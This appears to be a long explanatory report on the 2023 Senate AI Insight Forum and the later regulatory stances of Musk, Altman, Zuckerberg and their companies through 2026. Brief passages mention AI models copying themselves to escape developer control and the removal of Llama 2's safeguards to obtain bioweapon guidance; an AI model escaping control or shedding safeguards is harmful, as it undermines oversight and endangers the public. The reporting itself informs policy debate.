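# Technology executives at the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forum and their later positions on regulation

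## The September 2023 forum: who attended, what was agreed and how it is known

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence that the US Senate held between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, organized them with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first, on 13 September, drew the most attention because of its guests. They included Elon Musk of Tesla, X and the AI company xAI; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Sundar Pichai of Google; Satya Nadella of Microsoft; Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft. All but Gates were serving chief executives.

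According to Schumer, all seven agreed at the forum that government should have a role in regulating AI. They differed on what that role should be, and in the three years since, they have had specific bills to support or oppose.

The forum took place less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Congressional committees had already held at least ten hearings on AI in 2023, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald, and the European Union was close to a deal on its AI Act. In the United States, seven companies made voluntary, non-binding safety commitments to the White House in July, such as testing models before release. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined the day before the forum, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023).

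### Why Schumer wanted forums

Schumer gave his reasons in June 2023 at a Washington think tank, in a speech published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He said committee hearings were essential but not enough. At a hearing, witnesses read opening statements, then each senator asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated subjects. Schumer thought this was too slow because AI was changing so fast and Congress had so little past law to build on. He wanted developers, critics, unions and security experts in one room, "doing years of work in a matter of months". Committees would still write the bills. He told Axios for *CEOs tell senators* that his model was the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funded American semiconductor manufacturing.

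That argument supports a different kind of meeting but does not explain why the public was excluded. Schumer defended the closed doors separately on the day of the forum. He said that privacy let the guests talk openly, without a public hearing's usual limits on time and format, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area.

### The participants and the day

News accounts named 22 participants, whom the trade group CDIA collected in a single list.

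| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Technology companies, current and former leaders | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Bill Gates (formerly Microsoft), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Alex Karp (Palantir), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Elon Musk (X and Tesla), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Google), Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Trade associations | Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association), Charles Rivkin (Motion Picture Association) |
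| Labor unions | Elizabeth Shuler (AFL-CIO), Meredith Stiehm (Writers Guild), Randi Weingarten (American Federation of Teachers) |
| Civil rights groups | Janet Murguía (UnidosUS), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
| Researchers and technology critics | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Tristan Harris (Center for Humane Technology), Deborah Raji (University of California, Berkeley) |

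The four organizing senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, later published a longer official list of 31 names for the same day. The additional nine are colleagues of the people above, such as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Meta's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg.

Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, that each participant had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice, followed by a group discussion. Schumer moderated for three hours in the morning. After an hour's break, Rounds took over the questioning, and several executives, including Altman, stayed for the afternoon. The organizers invited all 100 senators and more than 60 came, but they could only listen during the morning session.

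The later forums were smaller. The second lasted half as long as the first, and about 20 senators stopped by, according to VentureBeat. One of the November sessions drew mostly Senate staff, according to a participant cited in the Washington Examiner article *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*. The largest AI companies also sent less senior people. According to Miller's lists, Microsoft sent an education policy director and later a vice president for defense work, Google sent a head of product for responsible AI, and OpenAI sent its head of preparedness. Smaller firms such as Cohere and Stripe still sent their chief executives.

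### The show of hands and the disagreements behind it

Schumer described the vote to reporters outside the room, in remarks his party published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*. He said he had asked the participants "is government needed to play a role in regulating AI" and that all of them raised their hands. He added that they held diverse views.

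The question was easy to say yes to. Participants could raise a hand whether they wanted only research funding and a few rules on election deepfakes or a federal agency that could stop a product launch. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who attended the second forum, told Miller that the vote set a baseline, after which the argument was about "what" and "how".

Participants disagreed over who should regulate AI. Some wanted a new federal agency, while others thought existing bodies could do the work, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has little enforcement power. Senators also disagreed. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, called for a new agency that same day, while Rounds spoke the next day of a pool of experts who could advise the existing agencies and committees, as News From The States reported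 in *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*.

The companies disagreed about licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before building or releasing certain models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had just proposed a federal authority that could audit high-risk AI systems for harms before granting a license. Microsoft had endorsed licensing, but IBM's Krishna spoke against it at the forum. IBM preferred rules on particular risky uses of AI to rules on the technology itself. Schumer said afterwards that the morning session had not discussed licensing in any detail, so Krishna probably raised his objection in his three-minute statement.

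One attendee told Jalonick and O'Brien, for their midday report *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, that there seemed to be broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. In an independent assessment, or audit, an outside body checks whether a developer meets a safety standard, but it need not have the power to block a release. For instance, an outside firm might confirm that a company ran the safety tests it had promised, publish its findings, and leave the launch decision to the company. Audits are a much smaller concession than licensing, which may be why more people in the room could accept them.

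The participants also argued about open-weight models, which executives usually call "open source". Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such a model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Meta's Llama 2, free to the public since July 2023, was a recent example. People in the room told The Japan Times (2023) that Zuckerberg, Altman and Gates took different views of the risks.

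### How good the record is

No public transcript of the forum exists. Senator Schumer's office published the participants' written statements for the second forum in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The official list of participants links to those statements but has no links for the first forum. Evidence of what the seven executives said therefore has to come from other sources, which vary a good deal in quality.

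Published remarks are the best evidence of what was said at the forum. Meta put its chief executive's opening statement online as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), and reporters obtained Pichai's prepared text. Both give the exact wording the speaker chose, but they were written beforehand and don't show what either man said once the discussion began.

Comments to reporters come next. They include Musk's remark that the industry needs "a referee" and Altman's comments on which models should be open. These comments are on the record and attributed by name, but each is only a few sentences long and was made in a corridor in front of many cameras.

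Senators' recollections need more care. Schumer is the main source for the show of hands and for Gates's suggestion that AI could help feed the hungry. He was trying to build a consensus, which gave him a reason to report one. His attendance figures were also imprecise, at "over 60" senators on the day and about 70 the day after. His account of the show of hands is less doubtful, because he gave it within hours, while the participants were still talking to the press, and repeated it to the guests at the second forum. Musk separately told reporters of an "overwhelming consensus" for some regulation.

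Much of the most interesting material comes from anonymous accounts, which are the weakest evidence. The forum's rules discouraged participants from describing it, so those who did asked for anonymity. In their midday report, Jalonick and O'Brien cite a single unnamed attendee for Krishna's position on licensing, Musk's warning about existential risk and Zuckerberg's mention of open models. In their evening version, they credit the same points to "attendees", so others may have confirmed them by then. The account of the day's sharpest exchange, between Harris and Zuckerberg over the safety of Meta's models, comes from two unnamed people.

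| Executive | Best evidence of what he said | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Remarks published by Meta | Anonymous accounts |
| Pichai | Prepared remarks, summarized by reporters | Brief comments to reporters |
| Musk | Comments to reporters | Anonymous accounts |
| Altman | Comments to reporters | Anonymous accounts |
| Gates | Schumer's recollection | Anonymous accounts |
| Nadella | Little beyond his attendance | Microsoft's endorsement of licensing |
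| Huang | Little beyond his attendance | Nvidia's voluntary commitments |

The forum provides hardly any statements by Nadella or Huang themselves to compare with their later positions. Their companies' positions at the time are an imperfect substitute.

### Objections to a private meeting

Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He favored stricter regulation than most of the guests did, and he objected to who was giving the advice. In Confino's (2023) report *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, he calls the event "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and says it should have been a public hearing.

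Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended. Two days earlier she had predicted that the companies would lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. Afterwards she objected that the press had been kept out and that senators had sat in silence. Her prediction was only half right, because other guests did push back. Harris challenged Zuckerberg, Raji challenged Musk over the safety of self-driving cars, and Shuler criticized the film studios with their chief lobbyist, Rivkin, in the room. But the senators had no chance to challenge anyone themselves, and the public could not watch.

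Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies the industry's power, did not attend the forum. She put the attendees' combined net worth at $550 billion and told Jalonick and O'Brien that she found it hard to see a group that wealthy representing the broader public.

Schumer replied that Congress needed experts to explain a highly technical field. In his *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he called the participants "a very balanced group", pointing to the skeptics from labor and civil rights organizations. Of the 22 participants in the table above, 12 were current or former leaders of technology companies. Schumer also said some later forums would be open to the public, but Miller, who followed all nine, describes the series as private.

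Raji's view is especially valuable because she criticized the guest list beforehand and then attended the meeting. In August she had complained of a "severe underrepresentation" of civil society and academia, in a post quoted in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. She was the only academic invited. At the forum she tried to steer the discussion from hypothetical future systems to failures already happening. She gave the example of GPT-4, whose good score on a medical school entrance exam does not make it fit to advise patients. Afterwards she said the organizers had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be". She could not yet tell whom the senators would listen to when they wrote laws.

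### From "months" to December 2026

Schumer told reporters that legislation would take "the general category of months", not days or years. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought a law was possible within a year. Rounds, Schumer's co-host, was among the Republicans who warned that Congress was not ready. By the next day, Schumer was talking about passing rules piece by piece, beginning with elections.

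In May 2024, the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group produced a roadmap for the Senate's committees. Their firmest recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from an earlier national commission on AI and security, and Schumer said someone had cited it at the first forum. The group's recommendations on regulation were far more tentative. It asked committees to work out when the government should require testing before a model's release, and to study the differences between closed and open models. Attendees had disagreed about much the same questions at the forum eight months earlier.

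*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. None was law as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, a compromise of sorts between a new agency and an old one, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest toward licensing because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

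The three current proposals also would not preempt stronger state laws, meaning they would not override them with a federal rule on the same subject. If a state required developers to report a serious accident within three days and Congress set a national deadline of thirty, a preemptive federal law would cancel the state's deadline, but any of these proposals would let the state keep it.

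## Musk and Altman: a federal regulator for advanced AI

Of the seven executives, Elon Musk and Sam Altman had most clearly asked for a federal body for AI. Both still say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Musk later backed a demanding state safety bill, while his company sued two states over other AI laws. Altman dropped his 2023 licensing proposal, and in 2026 his company again supported mandatory rules, though milder ones.

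### The case for a regulator in 2023

Musk based his case for regulation on the size of the danger. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who attended the forum, recorded that he warned of "civilizational risk", a warning he repeated to reporters. He told them the chance that AI would "kill us all" was low but "above zero", according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023). He thought even a small chance of losing everything justified being "proactive rather than reactive". The Washington Examiner's *Musk calls for AI regulations due to ‘potential danger to the public’* quotes him as saying that when something might endanger the public, "you want to have some oversight".

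Musk compared that oversight to a referee who enforces the rules on every team without playing for any of them. He called for a federal department of AI, according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI*. He did not say what powers it should have. Despite his warnings, he told reporters on his way out that Congress was not ready to regulate AI and should study it first.

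A person in the room told Edgerton (2023), for *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, that Musk advised senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to worry instead about "deeper AI" and data centers big enough to see from space. The advice suited Tesla, whose driver-assistance software federal safety regulators were already investigating.

In his prepared remarks for the forum, Altman said, "We need government to lead," but did not name a mechanism. Four months earlier, on 16 May 2023, he had told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a threshold of capability and be able to revoke licenses. Start-ups with small models would not have had to deal with the agency. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

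### Musk and the states

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was the first serious test of both men's support for regulation. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have judged that risk themselves instead of applying for a license, and the state attorney general could have sued them for violations.

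Musk endorsed the bill on X on 26 August 2024. He called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it, because governments regulate other products that might endanger the public. His endorsement is the best evidence that he meant what he said at the forum, because his own AI company, xAI, was building a huge computing cluster in Memphis and would probably have come under the bill. Most large developers opposed it. The bill would have applied equally to xAI and OpenAI, although Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had reason to inconvenience it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

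xAI has been less welcoming to other state laws. In December 2025 it sued California over a law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish a summary of the data they trained their models on. xAI argued that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law meant to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech.

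Neither law deals with catastrophes, so the lawsuits are consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047. They fit a narrower position, that government should guard against disaster and leave most other matters alone. xAI took the same position in Europe, where it signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. Still, in 2023 Musk spoke of oversight for anything dangerous to the public, which is much broader than the oversight his company has accepted.

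How Musk describes the danger of AI has hardly changed. When he testified in 2026 in his lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business, he again warned that AI could kill everyone. He was under oath, but the warning also helped his case, which depended on showing that OpenAI had abandoned a mission to develop AI safely.

### Altman's retreat from licensing

OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor in August 2024 that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. His argument was consistent with Altman's request to the Senate for a federal regulator. But no federal bill was close to passing, so in practice OpenAI's position meant having no binding rule.

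By March 2025, with Donald Trump back in the White House, OpenAI was asking for less regulation at the federal level as well. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, proposed protecting companies from dozens of state AI laws if they volunteered their models for federal testing, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Two months later, Altman testified before the Senate again. When Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be to America's chances in the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

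That was a reversal of his own proposal. Altman did not offer a better version of licensing than the European one he disliked, and he argued against the idea again a year later. In June 2026 he urged lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal sign-off before a launch, people familiar with his message told reporters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). He wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons. Trump had just signed an order inviting companies to submit models for up to 30 days of testing before full release. Altman's approach would have improved those tests but kept them voluntary.

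Altman's position shifted slightly the following month. On a visit to Washington in late July, he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation and "certainly" supported guardrails for cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). He said the government needed to be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he would not commit to making the tests mandatory.

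### What OpenAI asked for in September 2026

On 9 September OpenAI did commit itself. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He asked for:

- common testing and independent assessment of the most capable models
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
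- a duty to monitor models for behavior that violates human intent
- prompt written notice to any organization whose security a model breaks through during development
- shared measures of progress toward AI that improves itself without human help

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, including one on standards for AI auditors. Lehane admitted that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them and said it changed its position because of a "recent jump in capabilities."

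Lehane's text describes an alignment-evaluation gate, a test a model must pass before it can go further, as a step OpenAI had adopted for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. He did not ask Congress to impose such a gate on anyone, though it is often listed among OpenAI's demands. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), for example, includes "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among them. A legally required gate, with a government agency deciding who passes, would be very close to the licensing that Altman had rejected in June.

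OpenAI had been moving in this direction in the states for some time. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism," meaning that if enough states adopt similar laws, Congress may eventually copy them. He lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws OpenAI has supported, although Stanciuc notes that the company originally opposed the California law. The Illinois law requires outside audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised by the company's endorsement of the Illinois law.

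### Which FRONTIER Act?

Six days after his essay, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. This was the first time the company had backed a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

He was talking about the version that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. It required large developers to publish information about their models, manage risks, report incidents and submit to audits, with duties that grew with the size of the developer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the bill's "uniform national standard" as one for transparency, auditing and reporting. The standard covers what companies must disclose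 and have checked, but sets no level of safety that a model must reach. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill overrode state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covered.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that it still lacks binding safety standards, that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, and that Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. OpenAI's September statement cannot count as support for the current bill, because the company endorsed one part of a bipartisan proposal, for audits, and the revision includes a power to stop releases, a power Altman had spent June arguing against.

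### The calls for pacing

Between Lehane's essay and the roundtable, the debate moved from how to regulate AI to how fast to build it. Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. On the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development deliberately without stopping it. He asked the federal government for an exemption from antitrust law so competitors could coordinate. He also promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work.

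Altman backed him on Saturday and went into detail on Sunday night. He welcomed a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and said he was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). But he saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. He wrote that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case" before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Companies had mostly applied their earlier safety policies when a model was finished, by which time it might already have caused trouble inside the lab. Starting earlier is an improvement, though for now OpenAI decides whether its own safety cases are good enough.

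Musk's part in this is much less clear. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that Musk agreed with Amodei, but does not quote him. This secondhand account leaves unclear how much xAI would slow down, who would check, and whether Musk still wanted a federal department.

### Political spending

OpenAI's leaders have also made political donations, some to groups whose aims differ from the company's current stated positions. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. The Brockmans also helped fund Leading the Future, a network of committees that began that year with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for light national rules in place of state ones. One of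 its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which Lehane now counts among the laws OpenAI has supported.

A legislator deciding whether to sponsor the next safety bill would notice both the endorsement and the attack ads. The donations are weaker evidence, because individuals' donations are not company policy and people give to presidents for many reasons.

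### Would the rules shut out rivals?

Vice President JD Vance said in September that it felt "a little bit weird" to have AI companies begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. His remark reflects an old concern in economics called regulatory capture, in which established companies help write rules that end up protecting them. If an annual audit cost $5 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. A licensing requirement could hurt start-ups more, because they might wait months for approval while companies that already had licenses kept selling.

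Most of the rules in question avoid the first problem by exempting small companies. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Lehane wants federal requirements to cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and he says they should not entrench incumbents. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, said the bill tied coverage to large investments in AI research for the same reason. Such rules would bind OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI first and most heavily. They would cover a challenger only once it was spending enormous sums itself, and by then the cost of an audit would not keep it out of the market.

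Licensing is more vulnerable to the charge of shutting out rivals, since it lets an agency decide who may compete, and a challenger would need approval just as it caught up. Yet Altman went from proposing licensing to opposing it. If he had meant it as a barrier to rivals, OpenAI may have come to see it as too much of a nuisance to itself. He may also never have thought of it as a barrier. His statements fit either explanation.

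Incumbents could gain in other ways. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would help every large developer, so what a bill overrides matters as well as what it requires. An antitrust exemption would let the leading companies agree on how fast to develop AI, and such agreements can turn into cartels. But slowing down would mostly help their challengers unless the agreement bound them too.

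Groups with no AI models of their own want many of the same things. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked the Senate to require independent audits (ARI, 2026). They went further than OpenAI by insisting that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that states stay free to add their own. Since these groups also want audits, a company's self-interest is not enough reason to reject an audit requirement, but who writes the standard that auditors apply deserves scrutiny.

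### A referee who answers to the president

Musk's referee was supposed to be neutral. In 2023, Congress could try to ensure that by creating a commission whose members the president could not fire simply for making decisions he disliked, as a 1935 Supreme Court decision allowed. In March 2025, Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of one such body, the Federal Trade Commission, and she sued. In June 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* put nearly all federal agencies under the president's control.

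After the ruling, a licensing agency could hold up a model because the president was angry with the company that made it, and the agency's leaders would risk their jobs by refusing. This is plausible. According to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. The current bills in Congress would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president had always been able to dismiss, so the ruling did not weaken that design, but it removed the more independent alternative.

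Trump did not want a new regulator. He told reporters on 13 September that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued that Altman and Amodei could slow down voluntarily. That is a fair point about any single company, and Altman had said much the same. It is a weaker answer to Amodei's concern that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not.

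On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a voluntary framework to police themselves.

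The government soon began to supervise the companies' self-policing. Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The United States thus has something like the referee Musk and Altman once asked for, but it works from inside the White House, and no law sets out its powers or their limits.

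| Date | Who | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Licensing above a capability threshold; safety standards; independent audits | – |
| September 2023 | Musk | A federal AI department | Legislating before Congress had studied AI |
| September 2023 | Altman | Government leadership, with no mechanism named | – |
| August 2024 | Musk | California's SB 1047 | – |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Federal rules in place of state ones | SB 1047 |
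| March 2025 | OpenAI | Voluntary federal testing | Applying state AI laws to companies that take part |
| May 2025 | Altman | – | Government approval before release |
| December 2025 | xAI | – | California's training-data law (lawsuit) |
| April 2026 | xAI | – | Colorado's AI discrimination law (lawsuit) |
| June 2026 | Altman | More money for government testing | Government approval before release |
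| July 2026 | Altman | Federal legislation, without committing to mandatory testing | – |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory federal rules for frontier developers; four California bills; the audit requirement in the July FRONTIER Act | – |
| September 2026 | Altman | Pacing; a federal framework; independent auditors | Waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting |
| September 2026 | Musk | Pacing, according to the Associated Press | – |

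## Zuckerberg: releasing AI models openly

Mark Zuckerberg asked the Senate for much less regulation than Musk or Altman had. He agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards", but he proposed no agency, license or audit. He spent much of his opening statement defending Meta's practice of publishing the weights of its models. Meta later kept its best models closed, then went back to releasing some of its other models. It has also fought several rules that governments have proposed since the forum.

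### The forum statement

In the text Meta published, Zuckerberg called safety and access the two "defining issues" for AI. He treated safety as mainly the companies' job. He said Meta built safeguards in from the beginning, published its research, and had people attack Llama 2 to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). He expected access to the best systems to matter more and more to the prospects of individuals, companies and economies.

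He gave four reasons for releasing models openly:

- American companies should set the technical standard that the world uses. He warned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi.
- Developers can build in safeguards before release, by choosing the training data, red-teaming and further training. Cloud providers can add filters afterwards.
- Open-source software is generally safer, because more people can find its flaws and share the fixes.
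- Open release "democratizes access", which helps smaller businesses compete.

He also set limits. "We're not zealots about this," his text reads. Meta did not open everything, he thought closed models were good too, and he called openness responsible only "based on where the technology is now". If AI came close to superintelligence, meaning abilities well beyond any human's, Meta would "reconsider this approach". He did not say how anyone would recognize that point or who would decide, and he did not commit Meta to stop releasing models openly if it was reached.

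Fortune (2023) observed that the executives' recommendations "largely tracked with their companies' interests". Meta made its money from advertising, so it lost little in sales by giving a model away, and doing so made it harder for other companies to sell theirs.

### Harris's objection

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, challenged the claim about built-in safeguards. Attendees recalled him saying that engineers working with him had bypassed Llama 2's safeguards, and that the model then gave guidance on making a biological weapon. Anyone who downloads a model can change it, including by removing the developer's safeguards. Zuckerberg reportedly answered that people could already find such information online. Harris replied that the model's guidance was more detailed.

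Accounts differ on how attendees reacted. One senator remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention, while Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims* reports that attendees laughed at Zuckerberg's reply. The notes to Harris's podcast, Your Undivided Attention, confirm that Harris criticized Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

Zuckerberg was probably right about Llama 2 itself. Two months earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told a Senate subcommittee that existing models could help with biological weapons only incompletely and unreliably, though he thought this might change within two or three years. Zuckerberg's reply works less well for a model that can provide more than a web search. He also wrote that cloud providers' filters would cover the systems "most people will actually use", but someone planning an attack could run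 a copy without them. His comparison with software has a similar problem. Most users want the fix when programmers repair a flaw in a program, but a person misusing a model has no reason to switch to a safer version, and Meta cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### From Llama to Muse

In July 2024, as Meta released Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg made the case more forcefully in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that open release would ensure "that power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as TIME quotes it. He added that Meta could afford to release its models openly because selling access to them was not its business. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters thought Meta was doing so because it had come late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a powerful free model.

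A year later, Zuckerberg was more guarded about open releases. On 30 July 2025, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company's AI systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta would share the benefits as broadly as possible but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

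*Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) says that Meta's Llama models had "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley". Meta hired a new research team, called Meta Superintelligence Labs, and turned to closed models that it could charge for, starting with Muse Spark.

On 10 August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer with a single graphics card. According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), it has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use and change a model with few conditions. Zuckerberg promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. He also said that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether they were met, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

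That larger model came out on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model that has 816 billion parameters but uses 42 billion at a time, so that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. Meta said it released the weights because people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and because open weights help safety research across the field. It said it had given the model extra safety training because the weights were open, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it said would follow soon.

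The announcement also says that Meta wants everyone "to have access to the best models". Three days earlier, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) had called two models the company's "most capable models to date". Muse Spark Open could hardly have been the most capable American open-weight model if Wonder's weights had been public, so Meta was still keeping its best models closed.

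| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed, judging by Meta's later announcement |
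| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with commercial terms that let many developers use it free |

### Meta and the regulators

Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which Musk supported. It argued that the bill would discourage open releases by exposing developers to legal risk for what other people did with their models. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block a customer, but it has little control over a model once others have downloaded it. This lack of control also worried the bill's supporters, who wanted developers to consider possible misuse before releasing a model.

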